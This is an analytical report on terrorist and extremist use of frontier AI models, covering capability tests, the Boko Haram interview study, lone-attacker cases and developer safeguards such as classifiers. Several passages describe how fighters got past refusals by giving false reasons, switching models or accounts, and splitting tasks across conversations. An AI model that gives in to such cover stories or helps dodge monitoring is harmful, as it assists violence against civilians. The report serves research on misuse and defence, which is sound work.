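On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, about 60% less.

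Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once detected. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The institute has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows how Mythos 5.2 would do.

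The best models still fail the hardest tests on real products. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the "elite" level. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three groups. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that challenges people find difficult are not always difficult for a model.

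OpenAI rates the Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies this rating to a model that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks.

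Most attackers don't need anything so advanced. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The models made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. An armed group would probably benefit in the same way at first, by breaking into badly maintained systems rather than defence ministries.

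### Chemistry and biology

Developers focus on this field because a successful attack could kill a very large number of people. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026) notes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled chemical, biological or cyber attack by terrorists as a credible concern.

The AI Security Institute's trends report compares models with specialists at three stages of laboratory work, starting with knowledge. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts in biology, or roughly 61%, and chemistry scores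 were catching up.

Next, models had to write full instructions for an experiment. The institute marks the instructions out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing and the experiment would fail. Models began to pass in late 2024, and laboratory staff carried out some of the instructions and confirmed that they worked. The third stage is the troubleshooting test, in which the best models already beat human experts by a wide margin.

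All three scores come from models released by October 2025, so they understate what current models can do. They also measure only the written part of the work. A group would still need materials that governments control, a place to work, and people with steady hands and enough experience to recognize when a sample has gone wrong.

Anthropic describes its levels of concern by who would benefit. According to its documentation for Mythos 5.1, a model at the CB-1 level "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, which both GPT-6.2 models reach, corresponds roughly to CB-1. At these levels, the companies add safeguards intended to block dangerous help.

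Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty. It had called the decision on the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Outsiders can only partly check such a judgement. The evidence for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview included trials with human participants, attempts by experts to obtain harmful help, and automated tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 decision relies heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. CB-1 is the level that matters for most armed groups, since they would have little reason to invent a weapon if they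 could make an existing one.

### Persuasion and propaganda

Armed groups depend on persuasion for recruits, money and local support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses of AI in terrorism. A model can produce text, images, audio and video at very low cost and adapt them to different audiences. A group that once needed a translator, an editor and a designer can now publish in several languages with one competent volunteer.

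The material may not change anyone's mind, but the AI Security Institute noted in its trends report that models were becoming more persuasive at a time when people were increasingly using AI to research political issues.

A model's ability to hold conversations may help an armed group more than its ability to make videos cheaply. Recruiters already talk to possible members one at a time, and people who contact a group online have chosen to listen. A model could hold many such conversations at once and answer each person's objections.

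A model that is good at changing people's views on political issues would not necessarily be good at recruiting, which requires persuading someone to risk prison or death.

### Long tasks

An agent that can work for hours without help could fill in for some of the skilled staff a group lacks, such as a programmer, a bookkeeper or a video editor. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a given success rate. The AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

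These horizons have grown quickly. In November 2025 the institute thought that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2. The growth over a year is:

yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, or about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Mythos Preview, announced seven months later, completed all six of the AI Security Institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The institute cautions that six tasks are few and that it has little data on how long they take humans, but progress had clearly outpaced its trend.

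These tasks are well defined and have clear criteria for success. Ordinary work is messier, and even the leading models fell short in Hong's office tests. An agent also needs someone to assign the work, connect it to the right tools and notice when it has gone wrong. Some of the software for this is easy to get. The attackers in the NCSC's warning used frameworks that security professionals built to test their own defences.

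Replacing staff with an agent also helps a secret organisation because it has to trust fewer people. Any specialist it recruits may inform on it or leave. If the agent runs on a closed model, though, the provider may see the work.

### Why developers can't leave the dangerous parts out

All these abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves lawful and harmful purposes. A chemist who asks why a reaction produced too little of a compound needs the model to reason about temperature, impurities and technique, and so does someone making a weapon. Similarly, a mechanic repairing an armed group's truck would ask the same question about an overheating engine as a mechanic repairing a farmer's.

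A developer can remove some specialised weapons material from the training data. But a model that has enough knowledge of chemistry to help a chemist can often reconstruct part of what is missing, and removing the underlying chemistry would make the model useless to her. The chemist and a member of an armed group differ in their intentions, which the model can only infer from the conversation.

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both start by looking for weaknesses. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff at the AI Security Institute used frontier models to search the institute's own computer systems for weaknesses. An intruder would look for the same weaknesses, but to exploit them rather than repair them. Anthropic sells the ability to find such weaknesses. It limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but any of its large business customers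 could buy a security product that ran on the same model.

Blocking whole subjects therefore hinders legitimate work too. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model as "sometimes comically" broad. OpenAI accepts that its checks on GPT-6 Astra will sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. It says the model also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts flagged as high risk, but this helps only if the company has reason to suspect the user.

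### What a group would still have to supply

The table lists the abilities by how much they require of a group, from least to most. This order is a judgement based on the evidence above, because no study has ranked the abilities on a common scale.

| Capability | Organisation | Material | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from scattered information | One person | A phone and a connection | Telling good answers from bad |
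| Propaganda and persuasion | One or two people with a way to reach an audience | Accounts that platforms don't close | Knowing what the audience cares about |
| Operating and repairing equipment | A small team | The equipment, tools and spare parts | Some mechanical experience |
| Long tasks done by agents | Someone to assign and check work | A paid account or rented hardware | Enough knowledge to spot mistakes |
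| Cyber operations | A small team | Computing power and a model that will comply | Running the tools, and turning access into money or damage |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A disciplined team working in secret for months or years | Controlled materials and a laboratory | Hands-on scientific experience |

Radiological and nuclear weapons would come last, because a group that cannot get the material gains almost nothing from advice. The order in the middle of the table is less certain, since a group that already has a good programmer might find hacking easier than maintaining a fleet of vehicles.

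Past behaviour suggests that most groups will begin with the capabilities in the first few rows. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS likewise expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Developers have focused most of their testing on the capabilities in the last two rows, where a single success could do the most damage. The Breaking Defense article urges them to give conventional attacks similar weight. Such attacks are more likely, as guns and explosives already kill thousands of people every year, but there is still reason to concentrate on biology because one rare event could outweigh many years of ordinary attacks.

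The order will probably change as models improve. Cyber operations seem likely to move up fastest, because what they still require is mostly skill, and the Zero Energy results show models supplying more of it at a falling price. Chemical and biological weapons should move up more slowly, because a better model can correct a novice's technique but cannot provide the materials or do the lab work.

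## What have armed groups and lone attackers done with them?

The fullest account of an armed group using frontier models is a study of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria by Antonia Juelich, who researches terrorism and technology. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it on 10 July 2026. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that outsiders had until then relied mostly on the traces such groups leave in forums and messaging apps, and had concluded that the groups used AI largely for propaganda and recruitment. Those traces were likely to overrepresent propaganda, since groups keep their planning hidden.

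Boko Haram has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million around Lake Chad. The movement is now split into two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) belongs to the Islamic State's global network. News reports often call the other faction, Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS), simply Boko Haram.

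Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, reported that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Juelich told France 24 that people opened up to her because she had worked on the group for almost a decade.

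The former members mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All six are commercial products, which fits CSIS's expectation that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools rather than develop their own.

### Training, units and accounts

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives held repeated in-person training sessions between 2023 and 2025. HSToday reports that roughly 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across ISWAP's territory attended one session. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) relays a former commander's account of one such workshop, where dozens of members sat around a big screen and he saw OpenAI's logo for the first time. Members called the trainers "the white guys", and Chow describes the trainers as likely members of the Islamic State network.

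The trainers supplied laptops with encryption and with VPNs, which hide a user's location. They also set up accounts, taught commanders how to phrase requests and get around refusals, and answered questions afterwards. Some of the training took place online, according to ASIS International, and Islamic State operatives also provided paid subscriptions. Former JAS members said their faction had also received AI training, through different jihadist contacts. Juelich concluded that knowledge of AI was spreading through the same routes armed groups had long used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics.

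Both factions then set up dedicated AI units of five to 20 people each behind the front line. The units queried the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a model and sent back the answer. Leaders restricted access to trusted, trained operators because they wanted to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

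This arrangement probably makes the models more useful to the group. Someone who uses several models every day can compare their answers and learn where they go wrong, which a novice usually cannot do. The unit also keeps its skills when one member dies or defects. But it sends many alarming questions through a few accounts, which should make those accounts easier for a provider to notice. A faction that lost its unit would also lose most of its access at once.

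### What the fighters asked for

Before attacks, the units used models to identify captured military hardware, fix faulty weapons and improve explosive devices. ISWAP members described using AI to learn how to operate and maintain specialised firearms they had stolen, which resembles the Breaking Defense article's hypothetical case of militants who could not operate a captured machine gun. A former JAS commander said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. The fighters had also learned about new types of explosive device from chatbots, according to *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report published by eNCA. Some of those interviewed said that they had used AI to build better armed drones.

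Former members said that commanders consulted AI during operations about changes in tactics and used it afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said the group had learned, with the help of AI, that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense.

After seeing motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film, ISWAP fighters used AI to work out how to jump the trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases. They practised repeatedly and crossed the trenches in a later attack. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*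 (2026). The motorcycle riders, however, still learned by trial and error even with the model's advice.

Many requests were ordinary. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the fighters understood AI as a general-purpose technology and asked it about whatever came up. A provider would have little reason to refuse a question about motorcycle jumps or vehicle repair, even if it read the conversation. But Juelich told AFP that safeguards should have stopped the questions about explosives.

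The models sometimes refused requests, but former members described the restrictions as "manageable rather than prohibitive", according to ADF Magazine. Trained users gave a false reason for asking, tried a different model, changed accounts or asked the foreign trainers for help. A refusal from one company therefore often only delayed the group.

Some former members also said the group had earlier considered mass-casualty weapons. Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Juelich described the group's use of AI as conventional. But she treated the group's enthusiasm for AI, combined with its openness to such weapons, as a warning.

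### How strong is the testimony?

Juelich (2026) states in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026. AFP reports that the testimony covers 2023 and 2024, though one former militant could describe use as late as 2025. (Small Wars Journal dates the interviews mainly to 2023–2024, apparently confusing the two periods.) Some interviewees were therefore recalling training sessions from two or more years earlier.

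Former fighters may exaggerate how advanced their units were to seem important, or leave out their own part for fear of prosecution. The factions restricted access so tightly that some interviewees may have known about the models only from colleagues. Juelich's sample included commanders and specialists, who would know more, but 27 interviews are too few to establish how often two large factions used AI or how many of their attacks it affected.

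The testimony is still good evidence that both factions used commercial models in an organised way. The factions are rivals with different outside contacts, yet their former members described similar units and similar uses. The story of 18 deaths in motorcycle training does not sound like a boast. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. The national security expert Rebecca Hersman told the Washington Examiner that they also matched her research, which had found terrorists using AI to conduct surveillance, choose targets and get basic guidance on bombs.

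Juelich's interviews are much better evidence that the factions used AI models than that the models made them more dangerous. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members credited AI with stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but the factions were also getting advice from foreign operatives, experimenting with drones and learning from years of fighting. Commanders who had just lost 60 of 200 men had good reason to try smaller units whether or not a chatbot suggested it. To estimate how much AI helped, researchers would need to know what the same people could have done with the same trainers, manuals and search engines but without AI, and interviews cannot show that.

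ASIS International quotes a sentence from the study that seems to go further. According to that sentence, parallel gains in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", which no single gain could have made possible. As a finding about particular Boko Haram attacks, this is hard to reconcile with the study's stated limits, so it is safer to read it as an argument about how such gains could combine. Klein more modestly called AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026).

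Juelich also did not test whether the fighters' ways around refusals still work. The evidence is about the safeguards of 2023 to 2025, although HSToday's article states that the findings show "current safeguards" have failed to stop organised misuse consistently. The interviews are therefore little guide to how often a current model would refuse. Models have also become much more capable since the period they cover, so the interviews probably understate how useful a current model would be if it complied.

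### How the companies and Juelich responded

When the study came out, AI companies told the New York Times that their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024, the year most of the testimony describes. ASIS International called that debatable. OpenAI later told the Washington Examiner that it prohibits terrorist and violent extremist activity and designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. It said it can also disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic pointed to its automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and its spokesperson said that no single company can counter these threats alone.

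Neither statement, as the newspaper reported them, addressed whether the company had found accounts that Boko Haram used. That would be the most useful thing to know, because the provider of a closed model may hold records that could confirm or correct a former fighter's memory. But the company may be unable to identify the accounts, because the units hid their location and had help from abroad with payments. Hersman argued more broadly that companies can see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies hold classified reports and researchers have interviews, but nobody has a secure way to combine the three.

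Juelich argued that strong safeguards at one company do little for society if other companies neglect theirs. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she told the newspaper. Her findings support this, since the factions used six competing products and could try another if one refused a question.

On 2 December 2026, Juelich wrote in the online journal Lawfare that the US government was only slowly recognising a danger that terrorist groups had seen long before. She said former members had told her they began using AI years earlier. She also cited a new test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable attack plans. The test used recent models, which her interviews could not cover.

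### Other jihadist groups

Juelich argues that ISWAP is unlikely to be the only affiliate with such training, because the Islamic State spreads technical skills among its provinces and runs them as an integrated network. This inference is reasonable, but no study of another affiliate offers comparable interviews to support it.

Outside Nigeria, most of the evidence still concerns propaganda. Fortune (2025) reports that militant groups began using AI as soon as programs such as ChatGPT became widely available, and that they increasingly use it to make realistic photographs and video. *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) finds that the Islamic State relies more on such tools for propaganda, recruitment and cyber operations, but worries about anonymity, which is a sensible concern for anyone using a closed model. The trainers who gave ISWAP laptops with VPNs and encryption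 seem to have shared that concern.

The Islamic State's Khorasan branch, based in Afghanistan, attracted wide attention in 2024 with an AI-generated news presenter. An assessment by the research network GNET found that such presenters had not become an established method, and that terrorist groups still mainly used older tools to produce sound, pictures and video. It also found that none of the public cases at the time involved abilities that would have been hard to get by other means. The assessment predates the Boko Haram study, but that study's more serious claims would not clearly overturn its findings. The former fighters described getting faster and better answers, but the study does not show that they could not have found those answers elsewhere.

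Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch revived its English-language magazine *Inspire* in late 2023, and the early 2026 edition encouraged readers in the West to acquire bomb-making materials, according to the Atlantic Council. The think tank calls generative AI a force multiplier for terrorist propaganda. AI could make such a magazine cheaper to produce, but al-Qaeda was publishing *Inspire* more than a decade before ChatGPT existed.

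The German broadcaster DW reported that researchers believe Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help it modify drones. They inferred this from how the group uses its drones, so the evidence is less direct than the testimony from Nigeria.

Supporters without a formal unit help one another instead. DW also reported that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who study online extremism at Moonshot, found channels on the messaging app Telegram devoted to AI. Extremists there shared prompts and links to conversations, discussed how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Both Islamic State supporters and right-wing extremists took part in such discussions. An isolated person can therefore learn some of what trainers taught ISWAP's commanders, but without the laptops or follow-up help.

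### Lone attackers

Police can search a suspect's phone and computer, so individual attackers sometimes leave better records than armed groups do. The London-based organisation Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) counted more than 30 cases in which AI had "acted as an operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to" more than 70 deaths.

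The announcement does not define "linked to". It most naturally means that more than 70 people died in incidents where someone had used AI at some stage. Those people might have died even without the AI. If a gunman asked a chatbot when a shopping centre was busiest and then killed ten people, all ten deaths would presumably count as linked to AI, even though he could have found out by watching the centre himself. The announcement also does not specify whether the figure includes attackers who died.

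The tracker counts only public cases, so it misses plots that police have kept quiet and conversations that nobody has found. It also covers more than terrorism, because some people who commit mass violence have no clear ideology. Researchers increasingly study such people alongside extremists. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), for example, introduces a report that compares how four categories of attacker use AI tools.

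Plots involving commercial AI increased significantly during 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber that Small Wars Journal summarises. The plotters used AI to learn faster, do research, visualise scenarios and get step-by-step guidance. Some of the increase is probably because chatbots have spread into everyday life and investigators now know to look for them. The increase does not by itself mean that there are more plots overall.

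On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven other people. Las Vegas police later released questions he had put to ChatGPT, including some about explosives. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said this was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the model had given only information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

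Livelsberger used the model to prepare, and it may have saved him time. But he had years of military training, so his case is poor evidence that AI can turn a novice into a bomber. The FBI described the case as a suicide.

On 17 May, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called the attack terrorism. In June, federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with large quantities of chemicals for explosives. According to an FBI affidavit in that case, records from an AI chat program showed Bartkus researching explosives. Park died in custody that month, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

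If the affidavit is right, Bartkus got information from a chatbot and materials from another person. Only the materials were hard to get without someone noticing. The affidavit is good evidence that he consulted the chatbot, but it cannot show how his bomb would have turned out if he had used a search engine instead.

Other cases are more recent or less well documented. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack out of extremist beliefs. According to *Tell me how to make a bomb*, a survey by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, police alleged that he had used AI in the attack's potential planning but had released few other details. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* lists attacks in Florida and in Pirkkala, Finland, as other cases in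 which the perpetrators may have used AI for planning. In Pirkkala, a boy stabbed three pupils at a school in May 2025. The 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada became the best known of these cases, mainly because OpenAI had not warned the police about the shooter.

Some violent episodes involving a chatbot are not misuse. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* describes Jonathan Gavalas, who went armed to the area around Miami airport in September 2025 under a delusion about Google's Gemini. He was not using the model to carry out a plan of his own. Refusing to answer questions about weapons would have done little in such a case, because the danger came from the relationship he believed he had with the model. Counting his case with Bartkus's would combine two problems that have different remedies.

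### AI-assisted hacking

There was much more evidence in autumn 2026 of hackers using AI than of armed groups doing so. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

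Investigators mostly attribute AI-assisted hacking to criminals and states. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Three months later, the company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation.

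Ordinary criminals seem to have been slower to change. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* describes a Cambridge-led study of underground forums that found very little discussion of whether AI tools were proving useful for cybercrime. Forum members who could already program used AI much as other programmers do, to complete lines of code and look things up. The researchers did not find the pattern of Anthropic's extortion case in the wider underground. Their data predate the rise of autumn 2026, so they can't show whether the same people have since moved on to agents. Forums also give a partial view, because criminals with a profitable method have good reason not to discuss it there.

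No armed group is publicly known to have taken part in the autumn attacks. Kozlowskyj lists cyber operations among the Islamic State's uses of AI, but that category is broad and does not tie the organisation to any of these intrusions. In March 2026, al-Qaeda's Cyber Jihad Movement announced that it was joining the hacking campaigns of Iran's wartime supporters, according to GNET. The announcement shows that al-Qaeda's followers are interested in hacking, but not that they have used AI for it.

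The absence of a known case is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for bombings. Armed groups usually claim their bombings, but hackers who want money or information try to stay unnoticed, and investigators may need months to identify them. A group could also buy stolen data or access from criminals instead of hacking. Still, a group would have reason to claim a disruptive attack, and none of the groups described here has claimed one that it carried out with AI. In November 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a future event, and made nine falsifiable predictions about how it might happen.

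## How do developers try to prevent misuse?

Every large developer has rules on what people may do with its models. OpenAI's rules prohibit terrorism, violence, weapons development, the destruction of property or computer systems, and attempts to get around its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Anthropic's rules prohibit designing and developing weapons, and the 2025 version also barred users from promoting terrorism or giving material support to groups linked to it.

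The 2024 and 2025 versions of other companies' rules differed in detail. Google barred content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models banned their use for terrorism, weapons development or military purposes, although Meta exempted American defence agencies from the military ban in late 2024. xAI's short policy barred users from seriously harming human life and specifically mentioned biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese developer DeepSeek banned military use of its V3 model, but in January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict how people use the product.

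A request for help with bombing a market clearly breaks the rules of any company that bars terrorism. A fighter's question about a broken engine is harder to classify, because it breaks a rule against supporting terrorist groups only if the company knows who is asking. In practice, a usage policy mainly gives the company grounds to close an account without proving a crime.

Developers rely on technical measures to enforce their rules. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that Isabella Duan and colleagues published in August 2026, sorts these measures into five practices. Two of them, filtering the training data and further training after pretraining, change the model itself. Two others, monitoring and access control (which includes identity checks and vetted access), operate while people use the model. The fifth is testing before release, which helps developers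 decide whether to release a model and on what terms.

Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If two safeguards each stopped 90% of harmful requests and failed independently, only 1% would get past both. But real safeguards don't fail independently, because the same cover story may get a harmful request past both the model and the program checking its answers.

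### Filtering the training data

Before pretraining, a developer can use a program to score each training document for dangerous content and discard those that score too high. OpenAI did this with material on CBRN weapons for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Anthropic published experiments with similar filters the same month.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues ran one of the fullest public tests of training data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects, and filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. However, these models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An agent with a web browser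 can look for that information itself, so filtering probably protects less in a modern product than in this test.

If a filter removes too much useful science, the developer may not notice until it has paid for the training run. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists two other ways to limit what a model knows. In unlearning, the developer adjusts a finished model to remove specific knowledge. In distillation, it trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model can end up without some of the unwanted abilities.

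None of these methods does much to prevent misuse for ordinary violence. Information about guns, vehicles and crowds appears throughout news, history and fiction, and a model trained without it would be useless for many lawful purposes.

### Training the model to refuse

After pretraining, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and similar but harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for telling the two kinds of request apart. All the leading American developers train their models this way. The training adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but a model that becomes too cautious will refuse legitimate requests from nurses, novelists and historians.

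OpenAI trains its models to refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence". It still wants them to discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons, leaving out operational detail where necessary. For example, a model should be able to tell a student why a bombing succeeded, but not how to repeat it.

Training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will, and this tendency can weaken. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards may become less reliable during long conversations. A model's response also depends on the information available to it, so if someone divides a project into small tasks and starts a new conversation for each, no single request may give the model reason to refuse.

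### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the service can block the answer, alert a reviewer or hand the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. The developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model, which helps when someone finds a new way past it.

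Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains some of the best evidence from real use. In May, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with two models from Anthropic's weakest class, because classifiers on the stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and it does not assert that the researcher intended harm. If its assessment is right, the classifiers made Claude's help much less useful but did not stop it.

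Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its *Constitutional Classifiers* increased the computing power needed to answer by 23.7% and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused only 0.05%.

Classifiers also struggle with dual-use work. In two other cases from the threat report, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds, so the classifier let most of their work through, as intended. The company concluded that it could safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users.

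### Why false alarms outnumber attackers

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in a million comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches every attacker but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag the attacker's request and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.1% of flagged requests would come from an attacker.

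The general formula is:

share of flags that are real = (a × c) ÷ (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of requests that come from attackers, c is the share of those the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it flags. In the example, c is already 100%, so the only ways to improve the result are to reduce f or to look at a group of requests in which attackers are more common.

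At a hypothetical billion requests a day, this classifier would raise about a million false alarms. If one person can review 200 flagged requests a day, the company would need 5,000 reviewers. A slower, more careful classifier could first check everything this one flags. If it kept all the real cases and wrongly kept 1 in 100 of the harmless ones, about 10,000 false alarms and 1,000 real cases would remain, which 55 people could review.

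Looking at whole accounts also helps. With the original error rate, a person who sends 50 harmless requests has roughly a 1 in 53,000 chance of getting three or more false flags, if the classifier's mistakes are independent. They won't be independent for some users, such as a toxicologist who may ask dangerous-looking questions every working day. An attacker can defeat this monitoring by spreading requests over many accounts.

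The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. Wrongly blocking an answer annoys the user, but wrongly closing an account can interrupt someone's work, and a mistaken report can send police to an innocent person's home.

### Monitoring accounts over time

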